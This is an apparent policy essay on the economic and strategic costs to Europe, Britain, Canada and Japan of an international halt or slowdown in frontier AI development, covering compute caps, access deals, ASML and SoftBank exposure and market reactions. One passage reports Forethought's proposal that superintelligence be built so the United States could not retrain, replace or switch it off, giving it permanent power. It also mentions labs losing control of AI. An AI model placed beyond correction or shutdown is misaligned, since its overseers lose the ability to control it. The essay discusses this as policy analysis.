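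MIRI's proposed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low for countries that want to build frontier models. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, Jupiter would reach the limit in about 29 hours. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would reach it in about seven hours, and a three-month run there would use about 300 times the limit. MIRI would also restrict research on training spread over many locations, the technique that would let members of a multinational partnership keep their data and machines in their own countries.

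A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would suit builders much better. Mistral could train a model with about eleven times the compute of Large 4, by the rough estimate given earlier, while labs already at the cap could not train anything larger. But letting Europe, Canada and Japan reach the frontier would also increase the number of developers who could make a dangerous mistake. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has objected on safety grounds to Europe copying the American approach. Washington and Beijing would also have to accept limits that let rivals catch up with their own companies.

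Pacing would help a follower even if it stayed the same number of months behind. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have since 2010, a lab eighteen months behind trains with about an eighth of the leader's compute. If states limit growth to a doubling each year, the same lab has more than a third. Its models would then be closer substitutes for American ones, so a threat to withdraw the American models would be less effective.

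*Europe 2031* comes closest to addressing the choice. In the epilogue, an interviewer asks the fictional Caroline whether she ever thought the world should hit the brakes. She says she would have done so, to give society time to adjust and safety research time to catch up, but Europe had no way to. She thinks that with real leverage, Europe might have forced the United States and China to slow down, or at least to talk to each other. *Europe 2031* itself sees a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, in the worst cases ending in human extinction, and calls for a stronger Europe partly so that it can reduce that risk.

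Gaining leverage first and slowing AI development later has drawbacks. Much of Europe's leverage comes from the AI race, because ASML matters to Washington only while American companies want more advanced chips. A strict halt would remove most of that demand. Europe would also have more to lose from stopping once it had spent heavily on data centres and labs.

Building frontier models therefore gives a country more influence over whether a halt happens, but also makes a halt cost it more. In the earlier example, a country valued the reduced danger at 200 billion euros and would lose 10 billion from a halt, so supporting one was worth 1.9 billion to it. Suppose building increases the amount by which its support raises the chance of a halt from one percentage point to three, but also raises its loss to 40 billion. Supporting a halt is now worth 4.8 billion. But if the country values the reduced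 danger at only 30 billion, building turns its expected gain from supporting a halt, 200 million, into an expected loss of 300 million. A government that backed a halt mainly because it would cost little would have reason to change sides once it had a frontier industry.

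## The case for securing access and using AI well

Other writers think that middle powers cannot steer or match frontier AI development. They want these countries to secure access to foreign models, adopt them quickly and protect themselves against misuse. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has developed this view furthest and is a direct critic of the idea that middle powers should work for a halt. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

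### Why outsiders can't steer Washington

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says that AI safety campaigners have mostly treated middle powers as a way to influence American labs. The campaigners have pushed for safety laws in Brussels and London, lobbied governments to press the United States and China, and sought signatories for a treaty. He thinks these efforts will do little to change what the labs build.

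Leicht doubts that European law can change how labs in California develop AI. In theory, a lab that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and since a separate model for one market makes little sense, it changes how it develops the model for everyone. But the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and the law reflects what people expected of the technology in 2023. Leicht thinks well of the safety chapter in the code of practice that accompanies the Act, but expects labs to ask the US government for help as soon as a rule becomes a real burden.

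Leicht also thinks the EU's method of setting rules for foreign companies gets weaker each time the EU uses it. Such rules work best when mid-level officials settle them before politicians and voters take much notice, as happened with the EU's data protection law. AI now gets plenty of attention, and Washington closely watches foreign regulation of American companies. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

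Leicht expects even less from treaties, because he thinks the United Nations has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Supporters of the UN campaign for "red lines" on AI reply that a text agreed now would be ready when politicians finally pay attention. Leicht sees no way any US government would let other countries decide what American labs may build. He considers a paper by ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, honest about what real pressure would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he thinks governments would never agree to such a plan, because each could gain so much by breaking the agreement.

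In terms of the earlier inequality, Leicht believes that q, the effect of a country's support on the chance of a halt, is close to zero, and that S, what the country would lose by giving that support, is large. His argument is convincing when applied to attempts to force the United States to stop, but less so if some powerful Americans want limits too. He was writing eight months before Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI.

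### What a global cause costs its advocates

A middle power has limited influence over the United States and many other uses for it, from trade to defence. Leicht objects that safety campaigners ask governments to use it on rules whose benefits go to the whole world. Many leaders now regard earlier attempts to export their values through legislation as a serious mistake, so they are unlikely to trust advisers who put a global mission first. Leicht gives the example of European data centres and frontier models, which campaigners have largely hesitated to support for fear that Europe would become another competitor in the race. A government worried about falling behind has little reason to accept that argument.

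The campaigns also do harm in the United States, where opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. And advocates who lose credibility over frontier regulation lose it on other subjects where governments could use their expertise.

The obvious objection is that a government protects its own citizens when it helps to prevent human extinction. Leicht acknowledges this in a footnote and answers that nobody has had much success persuading people of it. That gives campaigners a reason to change how they argue for a halt, but it doesn't show that a government convinced of the danger would be wrong to use its influence to push for one.

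He wants the safety movement to help middle powers cope with AI that others build. That includes defending against misuse, because criminals will see rich populations with slow-moving governments as good targets. An American government worried about misuse might regulate the models, but he thinks a European one can't, so it would have to pay for defences. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* suggests some, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and research on making models harder to misuse.

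Middle powers also need to avoid becoming poor. If AI replaces American workers, Washington can tax the labs and redistribute the money, but a country can do much less if the money it once paid in wages goes to foreign labs as fees. Leicht thinks that the growth gaps people joke about today could become a matter of survival. If the US economy grew by 10 per cent a year and Germany's by 2 per cent, the size of Germany's economy relative to America's would fall by more than half within ten years.

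He also fears that uneven access to AI could restart old conflicts, and that desperate middle powers might use their position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, a move he calls "economically suicidal". So he wants safety advocates to help write national AI strategies, even if governments then lose interest in regulating frontier labs. Middle powers might one day influence AI development again, but only from a position of strength.

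### Leicht's case against a pause

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would impose a moratorium on building data centres in the United States.

In his view, AI development is on a better course than anyone could reasonably have expected. Training takes so much equipment that governments can see who is doing it, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If development stopped and later restarted elsewhere, those advantages might be lost.

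A pause would also need support from people who dislike AI for different reasons, such as lost jobs, environmental damage or the power of technology companies. These groups have more supporters than those who fear catastrophe, so they would decide the details. Leicht expects them to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later. A ban in the United States alone would push chips, money and talent to other countries, perhaps beyond democratic control. Even a treaty could fail if one country stayed out and offered to host the labs.

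This last point is hard to reconcile with his claim that middle powers have no influence over AI development. Canada or Japan can't make the United States stop, but either could undermine a halt by letting the labs move there, if it could get enough chips. If the superpowers wanted a halt, they would need the consent of such countries, which could ask for something in return.

In June 2026 Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that an equal pause would affect the US and China unequally. The American advantage lies in frontier models and computing power. China is concentrating on making better chips and spreading AI through its economy, and could continue both during a pause. A fair deal would have to slow those down too, which would be very hard to verify. The commentary in The Brussels Times predicts instead that China would refuse a slowdown because it would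 preserve the American lead. Which country benefits depends largely on what the agreement covers. MIRI's draft would monitor or close chip factories everywhere, which meets part of Leicht's objection, but it would leave China free to spread existing AI.

Leicht is open to some limits. He told 80,000 Hours that a ban on superintelligence is too vague, since a developer could claim to comply by leaving a dangerous system weak at one trivial task. But he is sympathetic to banning closed loops in which AI systems improve AI inside a lab faster than governments can monitor. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he discusses why a coordinated slowdown might work where a pause would not. For now he prefers to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing of the labs, and regulate only the specific failures auditors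 find.

Most of these objections concern the kind of pause that American politics might produce, so they are of little help in estimating what a worldwide halt would cost Europe or Japan if states agreed to one.

### Bargaining for access

Leicht described to 80,000 Hours a way for countries to keep getting American models. A country would help the labs build data centres quickly in return for guaranteed access, a bargain similar to the one in *Europe 2031*. The labs would sell that country's companies any model they sell to American ones. He thinks an offer of a gigawatt within one to two years could win these terms.

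Leicht would rather strike these deals with the labs than with the US government. Britain signed a technology agreement with Washington, but Washington then brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI pulled back from its part of the plan. A lab with a large data centre in Britain would have its own reasons to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. The guarantee of equal access would cover only models that American firms can freely buy. For models that Washington restricts on security grounds, a country would have to meet American security standards, including on its ties to China. As of June, Leicht knew of no deal that included such a guarantee.

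Countries could also use their industrial strengths to bargain. Chatham House advises them to concentrate on one or two niches and offer these to the labs in exchange for long-term access. Leicht has in mind factories where an AI model suggests changes to the production process, sensors record the results, and the model learns from them. He wants governments to screen foreign takeovers now, before owners sell such plants for far less than they may be worth in a few years. He also wants subsidies for junior jobs, and looser labour laws so that workers can move to tasks that AI does badly.

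If Washington blocked access deals, Leicht thinks the allies should build a frontier model together. He puts the price at about 500 billion dollars over four years, rising by at least 100 billion with every six months of delay, and doubts that any treasury would pay. He doesn't think a cheaper model four months behind would solve the problem, because the Americans could use those four months to extend their lead and might stop revealing enough about their models for anyone to follow closely.

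Forethought relies more on threats. It argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should help, but be ready to change sides if Washington withholds frontier AI. In the extreme case, they would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They could also buy large stakes in the labs once the labs go public. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Forethought does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier models themselves.

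The second stage of Forethought's plan applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that developers design superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. Forethought admits that this is a lot to demand. For the restriction to bind, the United States would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean giving the AI permanent military and political power. Inspectors would have to judge whether humans could still defeat the AI, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

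*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, opposes using the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries build shared capacity where it matters most and make sure they can switch suppliers elsewhere. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the software and under which law. Competing on price would be hopeless, since China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

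Governments could support this through their own purchasing. EU public bodies spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, according to Brookings. One per cent of that would be 20 billion euros, twice the maximum that the EU and its members have offered for gigafactories. Some dependence on American suppliers would remain. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that Europe also keep enough skills and equipment to build a good-enough model quickly if it lost access to the best ones, a safeguard called "AI latency".

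### Whether existing models are good enough

People who agree that using AI matters disagree about how good the models need to be. *The smart second mover*, which Saa-Requejo wrote with a co-author at Silicon Continent, compares Europe to nineteenth-century Germany and the United States, which had the size to apply new technology well even though Britain led in it. Like Forethought in its hopeful case, Saa-Requejo thinks that competition between labs could leave most of the value to the firms that use AI best, and that the EU should therefore loosen its rules on using AI and make suppliers let customers switch easily, as it made banks open their systems to new competitors.

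That outcome isn't guaranteed. The mobile phone turned Europe's network operators into mere carriers for American technology companies, while Spotify and SAP built global businesses on platforms that Apple and Google control. Saa-Requejo concludes that European firms must combine AI with data and expertise that others can't easily copy. CSDS (2025), a Brussels research centre, also recommends concentrating on applications, because it expects computing to get cheaper and more models to become available.

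Caudron wants Europe to leave the race for frontier models and run a "marathon" towards the best use of AI. He compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari, which wouldn't help someone redesign public transport in Paris. He thinks last year's model can still do most of what companies and public services need. This is plausible for translating documents or answering routine letters, but much less so for defending a hospital against hackers who have a newer model.

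Leicht raises a similar objection in *Cut Off* (May 2026), arguing that good-enough models suffice only if rival firms have nothing better and defenders get new capabilities before attackers do. He expects access to frontier models to become scarce. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws, to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to just over 40 other organisations. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* says labs and US officials might favour American buyers because competitors could copy a model by training on its answers, criminals could misuse it, and computing power could run short.

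If Caudron and Saa-Requejo are right, a halt would do little economic harm, because European firms would keep the models that produce most of the value. Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, reports that another guest supports slowing down and is not very worried about growth during a pause, because society has yet to make full use of current models. A halt would do considerable economic harm if the value comes from ever better models.

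However, Leicht's own argument doesn't fully support the view that a halt would be costly. He accepted in the 80,000 Hours interview that Europeans might do fine in absolute terms, and said the greater danger was that they would fall behind in power. A worldwide halt would keep new models from Americans as well. Suppose a new model would save a German machine maker 10 million euros a year, but the firm would lose 30 million a year if only its American rival had the model. Access is then worth 40 million a year to the German firm. A halt would cost the firm 10 million a year if it would otherwise have had access, but would leave it 30 million better off if it would have been shut out. A country with better access deals would therefore lose more from a halt.

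### A catastrophe caused by someone else's model

People who fear superintelligence reply that access does nothing to prevent a catastrophe that starts in a foreign lab. If an American company lost control of a system that could overpower governments, no contract for equal access, choice of suppliers or modern car industry would protect Canada. Better cyber defences would help against criminals but would do little against the technology that Miotti wants to ban. Access deals could even hasten such a catastrophe by giving the labs more computing power and revenue.

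Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he thinks losing control of AI would depend partly on somebody making a stupid decision, such as releasing an unsafe system, and that this is less likely if several countries can withdraw computing power or supplies. He also expects people to make better decisions in a stable world than in one where most countries are in crisis. He concedes that he can't show step by step how data centres in Japan would make superintelligence safer. An ally would also have to notice the danger in time to withdraw its computing power or supplies, and it would learn little about what the lab is training next from being able to buy a finished model.

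Forethought comes closest to combining access with limits. It lists as one benefit of its plan that stronger middle powers might press the United States and China to slow down. But it expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. A government that waited until American dominance was in sight to ask for a pause would have the least influence, because Washington would need its cooperation least.

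## How much of their income depends on frontier development

A country earns wages, taxes and export sales from frontier AI companies even when their owners are foreign. The cost formula counts these in D, the income from developing and supplying frontier AI, and subtracts the payments abroad (M) and adjustment losses (A) that a halt would avoid. Ownership of the labs is therefore a poor guide to income, though the claim that middle powers have little to lose from a halt rests mainly on it.

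A company's sales overstate what its country earns, since some of the money pays for imported parts. Value added, roughly profits plus wages, is a better measure. Even that overstates the loss from a halt, because engineers can find other work. If a lab closed and its staff took jobs at half the pay, the country would lose half their wages.

### Labs in Britain, chip machines in the Netherlands

Other Alphabet companies employ Google DeepMind's staff, so its accounts do not give the number of employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The accounts do show that those companies charged DeepMind £1.01 billion in staff costs in 2024. Even if all the money went to people in the UK, it was only about 0.03 per cent of that year's British GDP of about £2.9 trillion. The bill has probably grown since, but even three times as much would be about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

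A halt would not end all of this work, since MIRI's draft allows narrow scientific applications. But the wage bill does not include the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, or companies that former DeepMind staff might have founded. Mistral in the EU and Cohere in Canada could keep selling their existing models. There is no reliable estimate of what either company adds to national income.

ASML is a much bigger exception. It expects sales of 44 to 45 billion euros in 2026 and a gross margin of about 56 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *Euro's STOXX Edges Higher As ASML Upgrade Validates AI Supercycle; Tech Leads* (2026). If research and overheads cost as much in every quarter as ASML expects in the last one, its operating profit for the year will be about 18.5 billion euros. ASML has more than 44,100 employees worldwide (ASML, 2026). Adding their pay, at an assumed 120,000 euros each,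 brings value added to about 24 billion euros.

ASML's value added is about 0.13 per cent of the EU's GDP of roughly 19 trillion euros. Its sales equal about 0.23 per cent, which is an upper limit because they include everything ASML's suppliers earn from its machines. Relative to Dutch GDP of about 1.2 trillion euros, value added is 2 per cent and sales are 3.7 per cent. Both figures overstate Dutch dependence, since ASML has staff in America and Asia and buys parts abroad. But the loss would still matter to the Dutch treasury. At an assumed tax rate of 20 per cent, ASML's profits would bring governments almost 4 billion euros a year, most of it presumably in the Netherlands.

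ASML would keep some of this income in a halt. Chipmakers also use its machines to make chips for phones and cars, and ASML earns money servicing machines it has already sold. If a halt halved its sales, the direct loss would be about 0.1 per cent of EU GDP and 1 to 2 per cent of Dutch GDP. The loss could be larger under MIRI's draft, which would monitor or close chip factories.

Pacing might cost ASML very little at first. The company expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, so it could lose some orders without selling fewer machines.

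Data-centre investment is harder to attribute to frontier development. Companies would still need data centres to run existing models, and might need more as use spread. Much of the money spent on a new site also leaves the country. If 6 billion euros of a 10-billion-euro data centre went on American chips, at most 4 billion would go to local builders, equipment makers and power companies. A halt would cost the country only the part of that 4 billion that depended on new models, minus whatever the builders earned on other projects instead.

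### SoftBank and the pension funds

Japan's exposure comes partly through manufacturers such as Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for chip factories, and Advantest, which makes machines that test chips. Their total sales would be a misleading measure of how much they depend on frontier AI, because Japanese equipment makers have also relied heavily on Chinese customers, according to International Business Times' *Nikkei Sinks More Than 2% as Tokyo Electron Leads Chip Rout*. Some of those customers make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which a halt might not affect.

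Japan also has a large financial stake in the American lab OpenAI through SoftBank, an investment group. SoftBank had invested 54.6 billion dollars in OpenAI by the end of September 2026 and valued its holding at 99.6 billion, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026). It invested another 10 billion on 1 October, which brought its share of the company to about 13 per cent.

SoftBank's whole stake in OpenAI, about 110 billion dollars, equals roughly 2.6 per cent of Japan's yearly GDP of around 4.2 trillion. But GDP measures yearly income, so it is better compared with what the stake would earn each year. At a return of 4 per cent, losing the whole stake would cost about 4.4 billion dollars a year, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. Japan would probably lose less than that, because SoftBank has foreign shareholders and OpenAI could still sell its existing models.

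SoftBank's reported profits are also a poor measure of Japan's income, because they include gains from revaluing investments, which national income excludes. SoftBank made 2.5 trillion yen in the July to September quarter of 2025, mostly because it raised its valuation of OpenAI, according to CNA's *SoftBank profit more than doubles to $16.6 billion on OpenAI gains*. In the same quarter a year later, it lost 1.12 trillion yen, although it had left its valuation of OpenAI unchanged.

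SoftBank's debt is a more serious concern for Japan. The group's financing costs reached 462 billion yen in that quarter, and the price of insuring its debt against default has risen to its highest level in years, according to ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026). If a halt forced SoftBank to write down its stake in OpenAI, banks and bondholders could lose money too.

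Canada's exposure is mostly through pension funds. Anthropic named the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, and any fund that invests in stock markets worldwide owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. There is no reliable estimate of how much of this wealth depends on better models. If Canadian funds held 50 billion Canadian dollars of such shares and a halt halved their value, pensioners would be 1 billion dollars a year worse off, assuming a 4 per cent return. That is about 0.03 per cent of Canada's GDP.

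| Economy | AI developers | Suppliers | Stakes in American AI companies | Data-centre investment that depends on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mistral: no reliable estimate | ASML's sales, 2026 forecast: €44–45bn, about 0.2% of GDP | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| UK | DeepMind's staff costs, 2024: £1.01bn, about 0.03% of GDP | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
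| Canada | Cohere: no reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | Pension funds: no reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| Japan | No reliable estimate | Tokyo Electron, Advantest and others: no reliable estimate | SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, October 2026: about $110bn, equal to 2.6% of one year's GDP | No reliable estimate |

These figures can't be added up, because they mix sales, wages and wealth. The missing figures for Mistral and Cohere are probably small relative to the EU and Canadian economies, but the missing figure for Japan's chip equipment industry could add noticeably to Japan's total.

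### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Share prices are another way to look for exposure. Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk soon backed it. Markets in Asia and Europe reopened on the Monday. In an event study, economists compare how a share moved after news with how it would probably have moved anyway, often using the wider market as a guide.

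European technology shares fell 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the STOXX 600, an index of 600 large European companies, according to The Business Times' *European shares slip on AI slowdown calls and inflation concerns*. The French chip-materials company Soitec did worst, losing 12.5 per cent. ASML was down 6.2 per cent in New York by mid-afternoon, compared with 0.3 per cent for the American S&P 500 index, according to finanzen.at's *Why ASML Stock Is Falling Today* (2026).

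Shares in companies that equip data centres also fell. Schneider Electric lost 6.5 per cent and Siemens Energy 8 per cent, according to Dow Jones's market report *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwächer*. But Germany's SAP and France's Dassault Systèmes, which sell business software, each gained about 5 per cent. Investors had feared for months that AI would take customers from such companies, and slower progress made that less likely.

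London's main index rose by 0.4 per cent that day, even though Britain has more frontier research than any other middle power. Two British companies, the accounting-software maker Sage and the information provider RELX, were among the biggest gainers. This doesn't mean that Britain would gain from a slowdown, because shares in DeepMind's owner trade in New York and London's index hardly reflects what the lab earns or pays its staff.

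Tokyo's Nikkei index, which is weighted heavily towards a few technology companies, fell by 0.81 per cent, while the broader Topix gained 0.74 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026). Mint's *Japans Nikkei slumps as AI leaders raise safety concerns; Topix gains* reported that 160 of the Nikkei's companies had risen in early trading and 64 had fallen. The IT company NEC and the recruitment group Recruit were each up about 6 per cent. SoftBank closed 10.7 per cent lower, but Tokyo Electron lost only 1 per cent and Advantest a little over 2 per cent, according to Mint's *Japanese stocks*. These two equipment makers fell much less than ASML.

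The event study is seriously weakened by other news that moved markets that day. Oil prices jumped after attacks in the Middle East, and the yield on German ten-year government bonds reached its highest level since 2009. Higher interest rates tend to hurt technology shares most, because much of their value comes from profits expected far in the future. In Japan, bank shares rose because investors expected a rate increase, which helps explain the gain in the Topix.

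SoftBank's fall is especially hard to interpret because, over the same weekend, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. SoftBank had already fallen almost 13 per cent on 26 June, after reports that the listing might be delayed, according to Business Standard's *Japan markets tumble as tech stocks come under pressure*. Investors may have been reacting to the longer wait before SoftBank could sell its OpenAI shares. But they already expected some delay after the June reports, so the call for slower development may have contributed too.

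Falls of this size are also fairly common. Between 17 and 21 August, three weeks before Amodei's essay, the average price ASML paid to buy back its own shares fell 6.8 per cent, from 1,618 to 1,508 euros.

The losses were brief. The STOXX 600 closed at 641.93 on 21 September, above its level before the essay, and chip shares also rose, according to The Business Times' *Europe’s Stoxx 600 rallies on tech, banks strength as oil prices retreat*. The Nikkei had also recovered its loss by 28 September, when it closed at 65,878, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls After Briefly Topping 67,000 as Chip Rally Fades*. Cheaper oil helped Europe's recovery, so the rebound, like the fall, doesn't isolate how investors reacted to a possible slowdown. The rebound might mean that they expected a slowdown to do little harm, or that they stopped expecting one.

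Ordinary doubts about AI spending later caused a bigger fall, when the Nikkei lost 2.65 per cent on 22 October as investors worried that American technology companies might cut investment in 2027. If the companies would have made those cuts anyway, a halt would cost Japan's suppliers less, because the suppliers would have lost some sales even without a halt.

### What a share price measures

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, with later profits counting for less. ASML had a market value of 674 billion dollars in June, according to Insider.gr's *Η ASML έγινε η πολυτιμότερη εισηγμένη στην ιστορία της Ευρώπης* (2026). At that value, a fall of 6.2 per cent removes about 42 billion dollars, more than the company makes in a year. Dutch income does not fall by that amount, because the drop reflects lower expected profits over decades and is shared among shareholders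 in many countries.

ASML's share price can fall even when its revenue is growing. Its third-quarter revenue was 55 per cent higher than a year earlier (finanzen.at, *ASML Just Delivered Excellent News for Micron Stock Investors*, 2026), but its shares lost 11.5 per cent in October as investors sold AI stocks (finanzen.at, *Why ASML Holdings Fell in October*, 2026).

Share prices also leave out most of what a country earns. They don't include wages, taxes, or the benefits to families and small firms that use AI. SAP's shares may rise because its customers have fewer alternatives, in which case its owners gain partly at the expense of European companies that would have switched to something cheaper.

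Amodei was calling for pacing, not a halt, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. Investors also had to guess whether anyone would act on the essay, especially as President Trump had played down the risks. Nobody knows how much investors thought it raised the chance of a real slowdown. If they thought it did so by 10 percentage points, a 6 per cent fall in ASML's shares would imply that a slowdown would reduce the company's value by 60 per cent. If they thought it did so by 30 points, the implied loss would be 20 per cent.

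The reaction is therefore better evidence of which companies depend on fast progress than of how much a country would lose. It suggests that a slowdown would hurt chip and power-equipment makers and benefit some software and service companies.

### Payments to foreign AI companies

Better models would also increase what European, British, Canadian and Japanese users pay foreign labs, and a halt would avoid those extra payments. Company accounts are little help in estimating them. *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google's Irish subsidiary had a turnover of 95.1 billion euros in 2025. Much of the growth in turnover came from search, so the total would greatly overstate payments for frontier models. Trade statistics can also mislead, because a German company that pays an Irish subsidiary appears to be buying from Ireland even if the profits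 go to California.

Future prices are just as uncertain. The Brussels Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 5 dollars per million input tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs 14 cents. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, American models' share of tokens fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in a year. If European firms also switch to cheaper models, a halt would save them much less. However, OpenRouter is only one service, and American labs still dominate the expensive part of the market.

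Even a large saving would not make a halt profitable by itself, because firms usually gain more from a better model than they pay for it, as the firm in Lyon did. Firms that buy AI only to keep up with one another are an exception. Suppose two French law firms each spend a million euros a year on a new model to win clients from the other, but their clients get no better service. If neither could buy it, France would save 2 million euros a year and lose nothing. Such cases probably exist, but no reliable estimate shows how common they are.

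### Firms and workers that a halt might protect

The rise in software shares on 14 September is the best market evidence that a halt would protect some domestic firms. But protecting a firm from competition doesn't always make its country richer. Suppose a European company earns 100 euros from a software service, all paid to local staff, and an American lab then offers the same service for 60. The customer saves 40 euros and the staff lose 100, so Europe is 60 euros worse off. If the staff find other work worth 80 euros, Europe is 20 better off. A halt would therefore help Europe only while the staff would earn less than 60 euros in other work.

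Most of the benefit would therefore come soon after the halt, by sparing people unemployment or badly paid work. If 100,000 European workers would each have lost half of a 40,000-euro salary, the halt would save them 2 billion euros, about 0.01 per cent of EU GDP. If five million would have, it would save them 100 billion euros, about 0.5 per cent of GDP and much more than ASML's sales. The number of workers whom future models would replace matters far more than the value of the protected companies, and share prices are almost no help in estimating that number.

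A temporary halt might only postpone these losses. Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading company IG, said on 14 September that slower development would improve the outlook for Sage, RELX and similar firms even if it merely delayed their loss of business. A delay would also help workers who retired before the new models arrived or used the time to retrain. Those who did neither would face the same loss when development resumed.

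## What they would forgo as users of better models

Most firms and public bodies in these economies buy AI rather than develop it. Under a halt, they would forgo the productivity gains from better models, which are P in the cost formula.

Forecasts of AI's effect on a country overstate what its users would lose in a halt, because they also count gains from the spread of existing models. An accountancy firm in Turin that bought its first AI model two years into a halt would still benefit from it. Users would lose only the forecast gains that existing models couldn't deliver.

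### How many firms use AI

Von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that 37 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and 66 per cent in Finland, according to The Brussels Times. Both numbers very probably come from a yearly survey by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. EIB (2025) asked companies about their "systematic use of generative AI tools to improve processes" and whether they invested in such tools in areas like marketing or customer service. The 37 per cent is therefore the share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

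Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported a much lower figure for the same year. Twenty per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Finland's share was 37.8 per cent.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two bodies count firms. The EIB weights them by value added. If one large company uses AI and produces half of a country's output, while nine small firms produce the other half without it, AI users make up 10 per cent of firms but account for 50 per cent of output. The samples also differ, since the EIB leaves out financial companies and includes firms with as few as five employees, according to Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025*. The EIB's weighting is better suited to estimating the cost of a halt, because national income depends on output, not the number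 of firms.

Use has grown quickly since then. In the EIB's 2026 survey, 67 per cent of EU firms used generative AI, compared with 71 per cent in the United States, according to Infobae's *Las firmas europeas mantienen la inversión pese a la incertidumbre geopolítica* (2026). A rise of 30 percentage points in one year is surprisingly large, and a change in the question could explain part of it. Eurostat's figure rose by only 6.5 points in the year to 2025. As a rough check, Georgarakos, Kenny and Meyer of the European Central Bank (ECB) found in a survey of workers that 44 per cent of those in the euro area used AI tools at least once a week in August 2026, and about 18 per cent used them daily for work.

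European firms get less out of AI than American ones. Világgazdaság's *Amerika már kaszál a mesterséges intelligenciával, Európa csak próbálkozik* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of EU firms that use AI say they already see its main benefits, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Since 67 per cent of EU firms use generative AI, about 14 per cent of all EU firms report the main benefits. Twenty per cent of EU firms also invest heavily in adopting technology that exists elsewhere but is new to them, compared with 44 per cent of American firms.

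The EIB and Eurostat figures do not cover the UK, Canada or Japan, and comparing them with national surveys that ask different questions would be unreliable. Even the EU's own figures for 2025, which describe the same economy, differ by a factor of almost two.

### What the forecasts assume

The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in December 2026 that fast and broad adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual euro-area productivity growth over the next decade. That would be a large change, because productivity has grown by only about 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year over the past decade, according to CNA's *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says*. With slower adoption, the gain would be about half as large, according to Key4biz's *AI, Bce*. In the same report, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, puts the gain at 0.2 to 0.6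 points a year.

In March, Philip Lane of the ECB's executive board gave similar figures. If firms took up AI as they did the internet, it would add at least 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth over ten years. If adoption continued at its present pace and reached at least half the economy, the gain could exceed 4 points, according to The Star's *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026).

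Economists often make such forecasts by multiplying the savings from AI on individual tasks by the share of the economy those tasks make up and the share of firms that will use AI. If AI cuts costs by 30 per cent on tasks that make up a quarter of the economy, and half of firms use it, the economy saves 3.75 per cent. If the 30 per cent comes from experiments with existing models, the forecast savings come entirely from wider use of those models, and a halt would not reduce them. Future models affect the forecast only if the forecaster assumes larger savings per task or more tasks.

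Vujčić's and Lane's scenarios differ mainly in how quickly firms adopt AI, and neither figure separates existing models from future ones. The effects of faster adoption and better models can't be separated completely, because better models could also speed up adoption. A small firm without technical staff, for example, might adopt AI only once a model needs no supervision.

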